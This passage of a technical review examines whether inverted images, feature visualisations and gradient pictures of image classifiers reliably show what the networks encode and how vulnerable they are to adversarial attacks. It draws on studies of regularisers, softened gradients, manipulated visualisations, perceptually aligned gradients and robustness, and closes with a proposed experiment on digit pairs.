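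Many searches add a regulariser to the loss, a term that favours some kinds of image over others. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argue that different regularisers are the main reason why earlier studies disagreed about whether networks see images as people do. They started from random noise and searched for an image $x$ with the same activations $g$ as a target image $x_t$, by minimising

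$$\frac{\lVert g(x_t) - g(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert g(x_t) \rVert_2} + \lambda R(x).$$

They compared three choices of $R$:

- no regulariser, so $R(x) = 0$,
- a "human-leaning" regulariser, which suppresses fine detail and favours images that stay stable under small shifts and similar changes,
- an adversarial regulariser, which rewards images that look *different* from the target.

For each network, they inverted 100 images and used LPIPS, an automatic measure of perceptual distance, to count how many results were closer to the target than to the starting noise. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

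| Network and data | Training | No regulariser | Human-leaning | Adversarial regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 63.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0 | 21.9 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Adversarial | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Standard | 0 | 16.3 | 0 |

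Without a regulariser, the adversarially trained VGG-16 looks no better than the standard one, but with the human-leaning regulariser it scores almost twice as high. With the adversarial regulariser, nearly every network scores close to zero, so even the adversarially trained networks accept some images that look nothing like the target.

Match rates also depend on how the images are judged. LPIPS gave much lower rates than people did in a survey, though both ranked the networks in a similar order. People matched 38.8% of the adversarially trained VGG-16's images to the target, while the rate with LPIPS was 4% in the same comparison. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the figures were 99.5% and 53.6%.

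The survey covered only images made without a regulariser. This leaves some doubt about the adversarial column, because the search optimised against LPIPS, which then scored the results. Some of those images may have scored as different from their targets without looking different to a person, although Nanda and colleagues' published examples look very different.

The starting image had little effect on these scores. Teterwak and colleagues observed that the random start strongly affects an individual image, but the two findings are compatible because the score records only which of two pictures the result resembles more.

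Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a regulariser, because a human-leaning one can hide what a network responds to. When their target was random noise, the search with a human-leaning regulariser failed to reproduce it because it kept removing the fine detail. Rao and colleagues' loss has no regulariser, which is an advantage here. They tried a Gaussian blur, which would have been a human-leaning choice, but dropped it.

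### Noise from gates in the gradient

In an ordinary ReLU network, the gradient itself can introduce noise. To compute how a pixel affects the score, backpropagation works backwards through the layers and multiplies the signal by each unit's gate. The gate passes the whole signal if the unit is barely on and none of it if the unit is barely off. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, argues that this abrupt switching hides a much clearer underlying gradient.

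His method does not change the network's forward calculation. When computing the gradient, it replaces each gate with the smooth curve $1/(1 + e^{-z/0.3})$, where $z$ is the unit's pre-activation. One example is the score $x_1 + 5\max(0,\, x_2 - 0.5)$, which has a single ReLU.

| Image $(x_1, x_2)$ | Score | Ordinary gradient | Softened gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.49) | 0.80 | (1, 0) | (1, 2.46) |
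| (0.8, 0.51) | 0.85 | (1, 5) | (1, 2.54) |

The two images and their scores are almost the same. Their ordinary gradients differ completely, but their softened gradients barely differ. In a deep network, the effect of softening multiplies along each path. A path through five units with pre-activations of 1 keeps 84% of its signal, while a path through five units at 0.1 keeps only 7%. Strongly active paths dominate the resulting gradient, which Satkiewicz calls an excitation pullback.

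He tested this on three standard networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and an 11-layer VGG network with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's pre-activations. He also softened the max-pooling layers in the same way. He then changed photographs from five easily recognised classes to raise the score of either their own class or another. The added features were barely discernible with ordinary gradients, but with softened gradients, features of the chosen class became clearly visible within about five steps. The weights, photographs and step lengths were the same, so the difference came from how he computed the gradient.

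The evidence has several limits:

- It consists of pictures. There are no ratings from other people and no similarity scores.
- Each search started from a real photograph, so the result already contained natural structure.
- The changes were large. The limit on their total size allows about 33 of the 255 brightness steps per colour value, if spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph.
- A newer set of weights for ResNet-50 made it harder to get good images with the same smooth curve for every unit.

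A softened gradient is also not the true gradient of the score, so a clear picture might show features that the network doesn't use. In response, Satkiewicz hypothesizes that a set of active paths becomes fixed early in training and largely determines the network's decisions, and that the strongly active units reveal this set. He did not test this by following networks through training. Göring and colleagues found that a residual network keeps its accuracy with random output sizes, as long as the signs are right, which gives some reason to doubt that strongly active units matter so much more than weakly active ones.

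Still, the experiment weakens the inference that a network lacks recognisable features because its gradient image is noisy. Feather and colleagues made a similar change to deal with units that were off, treating the derivative at one ReLU layer as 1. Satkiewicz also cites 2024 work by Linse and colleagues, who let more signal back through inactive units and obtained clearer pictures of what units respond to.

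### Why this matters less for linear gates

Satkiewicz's argument applies much less directly to Rao and colleagues' images. In a linear feature network, the derivative of each pre-activation is a fixed effective filter, so there is no hard gate to soften. If the sum of filters looks noisy, the noise must come from the filters, the targets or the loss's weighting of each gate.

That last weight may add noise in a related way. Satkiewicz reduces the influence of units near their switching point because those units are the least reliable. The tanh in Rao and colleagues' loss gives them more influence, so later in the search the image depends mostly on gates close to switching.

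The 90% threshold for the targets is another hard switch, since a gate just above it counts in full and one just below it doesn't count. A smooth target, such as the share of examples with the gate on minus the share with it off, would avoid this jump. Comparing the two targets would show how much of the image depends on gates close to the threshold.

### Correcting the gradient with a little training

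Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, gives the most striking numbers for the effect of the method. The preprint describes a way to turn the activations of one photograph back into an image without a step-by-step search. It starts with the activations of one channel, meaning the outputs of one filter at all image positions, and works backwards through the network's derivatives. At each boundary between stages, a corrector rescales every plane $v$ of the signal:

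$$v \;\mapsto\; \gamma \, \frac{v - \text{mean}(v)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(v) + \varepsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The final image is an average over channels that gives more weight to more active ones.

On ImageNet with a frozen ResNet-50, the reconstructions score 41.7 for structural similarity to the original photographs, on a scale where identical images score 100. The raw gradient, without correctors, scores 4.8, and a search in the style of Mahendran and Vedaldi scores 7.5.

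Shu keeps the network fixed but trains the scales $\gamma$ and offsets $\beta$ for 10,000 steps to make the reconstructions match real photographs pixel by pixel. A ResNet-50 has only a few thousand of these numbers, and none of them can create a shape, since each one rescales or shifts a whole plane. But training them is essential. For a ResNet-50 on photographs of pets, similarity (on a scale up to 1) was 0.473 with trained scales and offsets and 0.068 with untrained ones. For another network on photographs of birds, the figures were 0.378 and 0.014.

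Raw gradients are noisy partly because many networks shrink the image between stages by keeping only every second position. When the gradient travels back through the network, zeros fill the skipped positions, so a signal of (3, 5) becomes (3, 0, 5, 0). This can leave a regular pattern in the image. Rao and colleagues' convolutional feature network keeps the image at full size in every layer, so the noise in their images can't come from skipped positions.

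Shu's result shows that a noisy gradient image doesn't mean the information is missing, but it is weaker evidence about what the deepest layer contains. The method uses derivatives at the photograph itself, and these depend on the gates in every layer, including early gates that respond to the exact position of edges. A search that matches only the deepest activations has no access to those gates. The comparison with the raw gradient is fairer, because both methods use the same derivatives.

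Shu finds that each single channel's image shows the whole scene, and concludes that the channels share it. But the training itself may push each channel's image towards the whole scene, because every step draws eight channels and rewards them for jointly resembling the complete photograph.

Some of the comparisons need care. For a ResNet-50 on pets, the raw gradient scores 3.5 out of 100 in the main results but the equivalent of 11.9 in a later test, though both scores are far below the trained method's. The baseline built on Engstrom and colleagues' method uses different, adversarially trained weights, so its score of 7.6 on ImageNet doesn't isolate the effect of the inversion method.

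Even the image size used for scoring can reverse the ranking of two methods. On CIFAR-100 images enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels, Shu's method scored 0.329 and a separately trained decoder scored 0.603. When Shu scored the same outputs at 32 × 32, Shu's method scored 0.444 and the decoder scored 0.275.

### Clear images can mislead too

A method can also produce a clear picture that has little to do with how the network treats real images. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed this for feature visualisation, which searches for an image that strongly activates one chosen unit.

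The researchers built a small circuit of six units into Inception-V1, a network trained on ImageNet. For example, one existing unit might respond to feathers and another to doughnuts. A classifier in the circuit distinguishes real photographs from the synthetic images that arise during a visualisation. The circuit passes on the feather signal when the input is a photograph and the doughnut signal when it is synthetic. The new output unit then responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. When the researchers did this for every unit in the last layer, accuracy fell only from 69.15% to 68.74%.

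A second method needed no classifier. Visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that respond only to activations above normal levels. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had almost the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

A similar trick would work on inversion from gates. Add a gate with pre-activation $0.01x_2 - 0.01x_1 - 0.05$ to a two-pixel linear feature network. Its pre-activation never exceeds −0.04 for any permitted image, so the gate is always off and never affects the score. But its target is −1 for every class, so the search brightens the first pixel and darkens the second to keep it off. On a blank image, a thousand copies of this gate pull almost ten times as hard as one useful gate with a weight of 1. In a fully connected network, such gates could add any chosen picture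 to the image of every class.

Something like this can happen without anyone tampering with the network. If training leaves some gates permanently on or off, they add the same pattern to all the class images. One could remove this effect by leaving out every gate that has the same target in all classes.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. They compared the activations for visualisations of a class with those for real photographs of it, on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. Most of the network can therefore process a recognisable picture of a cat very differently from a photograph of one.

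They also proved a more general limit. Knowing the images with the highest and lowest activation, and both activation values, is not enough in general to predict a unit's response to other images, even if the unit is a linear function of two or more pixels. For example, $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ are both lowest for a black image and highest for a white one, but for the image (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The highest-scoring image shows only the sign of each weight, which is also all that a sign step preserves. With linear gates, one can avoid this problem by displaying the effective filter itself.

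These results concern images that maximise one unit, so they don't directly refute a method that matches thousands of gates. Later work has tried to make visualisations more faithful. Satkiewicz describes a 2024 method by Hamblin and colleagues that starts from a real photograph and exaggerates the feature a unit responds to. They argue that the network processes these images much as it does natural ones, but their method relies on strong regularisers. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend combining visualisations with real examples, and using them to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it.

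### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair comparison must use the same search for both networks, as Rao and colleagues did, but this is not enough. A setting can suit one network better than another, as Satkiewicz found with the two sets of ResNet-50 weights. The comparison would therefore also need to try several step sizes and step rules on each network and report whether the difference persists. It would also need the following controls.

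- **A target with a known solution.** Record the complete gating pattern of one real image and run the same search on it. At least one clean image matches this pattern. If the result is noisy in the standard network, the noise doesn't prove that the network requires a noisy image.
- **A target without class information.** Shuffle the targets among the gates of each layer, or use an untrained network. If the images from attacked examples look no different from these, they say little about the class.
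- **Equal numbers of gates.** If attacked examples leave fewer gates determined than original ones, drop gates at random from the larger target before comparing the images.
- **An equally good match.** A search that satisfies 95% of the targets in one network and 70% in the other compares a finished image with an unfinished one.
- **Gates that the search doesn't use.** Geirhos and colleagues' similarity test would be circular on the target gates, because the search sets them deliberately. One could leave out a tenth of the determined gates and check whether the finished image still puts them in the right state.

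The comparison should also include several retrained copies of each network and blind ratings of the images, all shown at the same size and contrast. For the noisy images from attacked examples, it would be most useful to start with the target that has a known solution, because this needs no new training and tests the search directly.

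## Do clear or similar-looking images tell us how easily a model is fooled?

Rao and colleagues inferred brittleness from two pictures. In the standard network, the image for 5 looked easy to turn into the image for 8. The inference has three steps:

1. The reconstructions of two classes look alike.
2. A small change to the input therefore turns one class's gating pattern into the other's.
3. Real examples of one class are therefore easy to push into the other.

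The accuracies under attack already prove that this standard network is brittle. We don't yet know whether we could have learned this from the pictures, for example if no one had attacked the network yet.

### Looking alike is not the same as being close

People compare images by shape, but the usual attack on MNIST limits how much any one pixel can change. Two short strokes that close the loops can turn a 5 into an 8. Suppose these strokes turn 25 black pixels white. The table compares them with an attack that changes all 784 pixels by 0.3.

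| Change | Pixels changed | Largest change to a pixel | Total size, $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strokes | 25 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Noise at the attack limit | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |

The strokes are the smaller change in total size, but they are more than three times over the limit by the attack's measure. So a pair of digits that is easy to redraw is not necessarily easy to attack.

Scale also matters, because unclipped reconstructions of a 5 and an 8 can differ by as much as 10 at a single pixel, even if they look similar on a page.

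Even an exact distance between the two images could show that a network is brittle, but not that an adversarially trained network is safe. If both images match their patterns, the distance between them is an upper limit on the smallest change that leads from one pattern to the other, so the patterns are close if the images are. But many images match each pattern, so the patterns may be close even when these two images are far apart.

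### From synthetic images to real digits

Suppose a small change $\delta$ turns the synthetic 5 into the synthetic 8. With linear gates, the same change shifts the pre-activation of gate $i$ by $w_i \cdot \delta$ in every image, real or synthetic. But whether the gate flips also depends on its pre-activation before the change. If the shift is −0.4, a gate at 0.2 in the synthetic 5 switches off, while the same gate at 1.1 in a real 5 stays on. In an ordinary ReLU network, the shift itself can also differ from image to image.

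The search may also end far from real fives, because very few of them followed their digit's whole 90% pattern in Geng and colleagues' networks. A short route from the pattern of a 5 to that of an 8 may therefore start where there are hardly any real fives.

### The class can change before the pattern does

An attacker doesn't need to produce the gates of an 8. It is enough if the score for any wrong digit exceeds the score for 5. Take a network with 100 gates where the score for 5 minus the score for 8 is

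$$g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4 - 2.5,$$

and the other 96 gates don't affect the answer. A 5 with all four of these gates on has a lead of 1.5. Switching off two of them gives −0.5, and the network answers 8 with 98 of its 100 gates unchanged. If the typical patterns of the two digits differ in 40 gates, the attack has covered only a twentieth of the difference.

The distance to the typical pattern of an 8 can therefore greatly overstate how hard it is to fool the network. The network could also misclassify a 5 as any of the nine other digits, so a 5 that is far from every 8 may be very close to a 3.

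### Do robust networks have clearer gradients?

A broader version of the inference starts from clear images instead of similar ones. It relies on the finding that robust networks often have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that changes that raise a class's score look to people like features of that class. This finding is relevant to images made from gates because, with linear gates, the first step of the inversion is the sign of a gradient. However, that gradient comes from the gate-matching loss and leaves out the value network's weights, whereas most research on perceptually aligned gradients uses gradients of class scores or the training loss.

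Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed the gradient of the loss for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gradients followed edges and other visible features after adversarial training, but looked like noise after standard training. The researchers then attacked the networks using much larger changes to the images than those used in training. The altered images often looked like real members of another class when the network was adversarially trained, but like noisy versions of the original when it was trained normally.

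Tsipras and colleagues' explanation is that standard training uses many features that are each only weakly related to the class. In a simplified problem with one fairly reliable feature and many weak ones, they prove that a standard linear classifier can be more than 99% accurate on ordinary data but less than 1% accurate under attack. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the reliable feature, so its accuracy is the same with and without an attack. A gradient that gives weight to hundreds of weak features would look noisy. The evidence from images is purely visual, and Tsipras and colleagues call these experiments exploratory.

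Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the visual comparison with a number. For an image $x$ and the score $\Psi$ of its predicted class, they define the alignment as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla \Psi(x) \rangle|}{\lVert \nabla \Psi(x) \rVert}.$$

It is large when the gradient points in the direction of the image itself. For a linear classifier with two classes and no bias, the alignment equals the distance to the boundary, so alignment and robustness are the same thing. A bias breaks this link, as three classifiers show for the image (0.8, 0.6):

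| Weights | Bias | Alignment | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (3, −3) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| (4, 3) | −4.9 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The gradient of the last classifier looks exactly like the image, yet a tiny change alters its answer.

Etmann and colleagues tested the relationship in real networks by training 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at several settings. Instead of using adversarial training, they penalized large gradients and varied the strength of the penalty. They then attacked 1,000 images per network. On both data sets, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment, although on MNIST the alignment eventually levelled off.

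Among individual images in an MNIST network, those with better-aligned gradients were also harder to attack, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation. Etmann and colleagues attribute this to the ImageNet networks being much less linear. Their results support inferring a network's average alignment from its robustness, but not judging from a single photograph's gradient how easy that photograph is to attack.

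The effect also occurs with a different defence, randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x + u)].$$

This average changes slowly with the input, so one can guarantee that the answer stays the same within some distance of an image. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and changed images to raise the score of a chosen class, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies. Recognisable features of the class appeared, as they do with adversarially trained networks. These features tended to be scattered over the picture when the noise was weak ($\sigma = 0.25$) and to form a single coherent object when it was strong ($\sigma = 1$).

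Kaur and colleagues judged these pictures by eye too. Their result makes it unlikely that only adversarial training produces clear gradients. But averaging over noisy copies also makes the gradient pictures of standard networks clearer, so we can learn little about the network before smoothing from a clear picture of an averaged gradient.

### Does training for clear gradients make a network robust?

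The studies so far found that robust networks have clear gradients, but inferring robustness from images requires the converse, that networks with clear gradients are robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by training networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked images. They added a penalty to the usual loss, based on the angle between the gradient of each class score and a target direction for that class.

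They compared several sources for the target. A simple one is the direction from the current image to the average image of the class. A more elaborate one uses a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into pictures step by step and can estimate which changes would make an image more typical of a class. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, as percentages of test images classified correctly. The attacks kept either the total change to an image within 0.5 or the change to each colour value within 8/255.

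| Network | Training | Unaltered | Total change limited | Change per value limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Aligned with class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Aligned with diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, per-value limit | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |
| Vision transformer | Standard | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
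| Vision transformer | Aligned with class average | 79.0 | 13.7 | 0.2 |
| Vision transformer | Aligned with diffusion model | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial, per-value limit | 62.2 | 42.8 | 24.6 |

ResNet-18 could not resist attacks at all before alignment training, but training it towards even a crude target, class averages, gave it a good deal of robustness. A stronger alignment penalty produced clearer changes and more robustness. This is the best evidence that alignment can cause robustness. The transformer complicates it, because the same kind of training left it almost defenceless against attacks that limit the change to each value separately. Either the crude target did not align the transformer's gradients well, or aligning them did not protect it, and we can't tell which from the accuracies.

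The experiment also doesn't justify inferring that a network is robust because its gradients are clear. *Training* a network towards aligned gradients changes much else about it, while an observer sees only the resulting gradient image. That image can mislead, because one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 (cited in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, 2026).

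A simple way to do this uses the formula that turns class scores $s_c$ into probabilities,

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{s_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{h(x)}$, so no probability changes for any input. But the gradient of every score gains the term $\nabla h(x)$. If $h(x) = 100\, v \cdot x$, where $v$ is a picture of a cat, the gradient of every class score will look like a cat, but the network will be exactly as easy to fool as before.

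*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* treats the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers as resistant to such manipulation. This can't be true in general for the gradients of class scores, because adding the same function $h$ to every score leaves the probabilities for attacked images unchanged too. The gradient of the difference between two scores is safer to interpret, since $h$ cancels out. Ganz and colleagues' training is also less vulnerable to this manipulation, because each class has its own target and a shared function can't match them all.

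*DeepDefense* (2025) gives a limited mathematical argument that alignment leads to robustness. If the gradient of the loss is parallel to the image, any change at a right angle to the image leaves the loss the same to first order. The argument doesn't cover changes along the image, which make it brighter or dimmer. It also applies only to very small changes, because the gradient may point elsewhere after a few steps of an attack.

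### On and off the surface of natural images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose an explanation for why robustness and clear gradients go together. Natural images fill only a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Changing an image along this surface gives another natural-looking image, while changes away from it look like noise. Srinivas et al. call a model off-manifold robust if it responds much less to noise that leads off the surface than to noise in general.

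Let $P$ be the projection onto the surface's directions at a given image. The share of the gradient that points off the surface is

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla f - P \nabla f \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2}.$$

If images have only two pixels and the second is black in every natural image, the surface of natural images is a line. A gradient of (3, 4) then has 16/25, or 64%, of its squared length off the surface, while a gradient of (3, 0.3) has about 1%. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, this share equals the share of the model's squared response that comes from off-surface noise. Having a gradient that looks like natural image content is therefore the same property as having low relative sensitivity to off-surface noise.

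They also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true distribution of each class, depend only on the parts of the image that carry information about the class. They do not prove that robust training leads networks to this ideal, but they argue that a network must respond to changes on the surface to be accurate and can ignore changes off it without losing accuracy.

To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at many strengths, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, to estimate the surface. As a measure of alignment, they compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, using LPIPS. Three ranges emerged:

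- With weak robust training, the networks were accurate but more sensitive off the surface than on it, and their gradients looked noisy.
- With moderate training, off-surface sensitivity fell while sensitivity on the surface stayed about the same. The gradients were best aligned here.
- With excessive training, the networks also became insensitive to changes on the surface. Accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients became less aligned again.

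A noisy gradient can therefore come from too little robustness or from too much. Accuracy on unaltered images helps distinguish the two. But the off-surface share is relative and doesn't measure how far an image is from the boundary between classes. For example, with the score $3x_1 - 2.9$, the gradient at the image (1, 0) lies entirely on the surface, yet lowering the first pixel by 0.034 changes the answer.

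The theory is less informative about ordinary MNIST. Srinivas and colleagues note that nothing in these images is irrelevant to the class, because each contains only a digit on a black background. They therefore added a letter "A" to the images as a distraction. The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

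### Noise that networks accept as a class

A more recent paper looks at all the inputs that a network assigns to a class, instead of at one image or gradient. For each class, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and raised the class's probability until it passed 90%. They repeated this many times and asked in how many independent directions the results varied. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$, their main measure is

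$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

which is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and equals the number of directions if it is spread evenly.

A standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack had a $d$ of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of one class, $d$ was about 10. Across 18 networks, those with a lower $d$ were more robust. But even the most robust networks had a far higher $d$ than natural images, and only the few classes with the lowest $d$ gave samples that began to look right to people.

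Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. Part of this result may come from the sampling, which starts from uniform noise that already varies evenly in all 3,072 directions. If tiny changes are enough to make a network assign the noise to a class, the finished samples keep nearly all of that variation. A high $d$ would then be as much a result of brittleness as a cause of it.

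The distances in the simplified geometric model are also much larger than those real attacks cover. In the model, a random point lies at a squared distance of about 500 from a low-dimensional class and about 50 from a full-dimensional one. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3.

The results support a link between robustness and recognisable samples across networks. But even robust networks accept a lot of noise, so a single noisy sample is weak evidence of which of two networks is easier to fool.

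### Robustness and reconstructed faces

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) studies whether recognisable faces can be reconstructed from a network trained to identify people. An earlier formula by Torp and colleagues predicts the reconstruction success rate from the network's accuracy on unaltered and attacked images. The formula's fit was 0.952, where 1 is exact, on the three training methods it was based on. The fit fell to 0.317 on a wider set, partly because adversarially trained networks gave far fewer recognisable faces than predicted.

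Most of the failure came from the measurement. When Smith and colleagues improved the search and scored the images with an adversarially trained classifier, the fit rose to 0.740 across 13 training conditions. For one adversarially trained network, a standard classifier recognised the intended person in 43.0% of the images, while the adversarially trained classifier recognised the person in 90.1% of the same images.

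This is good evidence that robustness predicts how well faces can be reconstructed. Inferring robustness from the faces is riskier, because the choice of scoring classifier alone can double a network's result, and because the face generator used in the search supplies some of the realism.

### A test on every pair of digits

Rao and colleagues' claim about the 5 and the 8 is testable, but it needs more than one pair and one training run. One could train ten copies of the standard network and ten of the adversarially trained one, and measure three things for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, such as "5 to 8":

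1. The image distance between the two reconstructions, after clipping them and scaling them to the same contrast.
2. The gate distance, meaning the smallest change per pixel that carries a real 5 to the typical pattern of an 8, taken as the median over many test images.
3. The attack success, meaning the share of correctly classified fives that an attack aimed at class 8 turns into eights within a fixed limit.

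For the gate distance, a fairer goal than matching the full pattern, which perhaps no image does, is to match the same share of its gates as a typical real 8. For a given limit on the pixels, one can minimise the total distance of the wrong gates from their switching points, then count the matching gates. One can then adjust the limit until the count just reaches the goal. The resulting estimate may be somewhat too high, because minimising the total distance doesn't guarantee the most matches.

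The attack should use only the class scores, so that it doesn't share a method with the gate distance. At an attack limit of 0.2 per pixel, the standard network misclassifies almost everything, so the success rates for many pairs could be too close to 100% to compare. A limit at which about half the attacks succeed would separate the pairs better.

One would then check, within each network, whether attacks succeed more often on pairs with smaller distances. The 90 pairs involve only ten digits, so they aren't independent. One can estimate the correlations expected by chance by repeatedly shuffling the digit labels in one set of measurements and recalculating the correlation each time.

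| Image distance predicts attack success | Gate distance predicts attack success | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The images are a usable guide to which digits an attack can confuse |
| No | Yes | The gates contain this information, but the images lose it |
| Yes | No | Something else, such as similar handwriting, affects both images and attacks |
| No | No | Attacks flip a few decisive gates, or work through the value network's input |

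Similar handwriting could also produce a "yes" in both columns. One could check this by measuring the pixel distance between real examples of each pair and testing whether the reconstructions predict anything that this distance doesn't. If they don't, comparing the original digits would be just as informative and much easier.

The repeated training runs also test whether the resemblance Rao and colleagues noticed between the images of the 5 and the 8 is meaningful. If the distance between the two images varies widely across copies of the standard network while attack success stays the same, the resemblance was probably an accident of one run. If the copies with the most similar images also misclassify the most 5s under attack, the resemblance is a real sign of weakness.

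Finally, one would have to compare the two kinds of training at the same attack limit. Suppose the images for 5 and 8 are equally far apart in both networks, but an attack turns 60% of the fives into eights in the standard network and 5% in the adversarially trained one. Image distance could still rank pairs of digits by how easily an attack confuses them within each network, but it would not show which network is more brittle.
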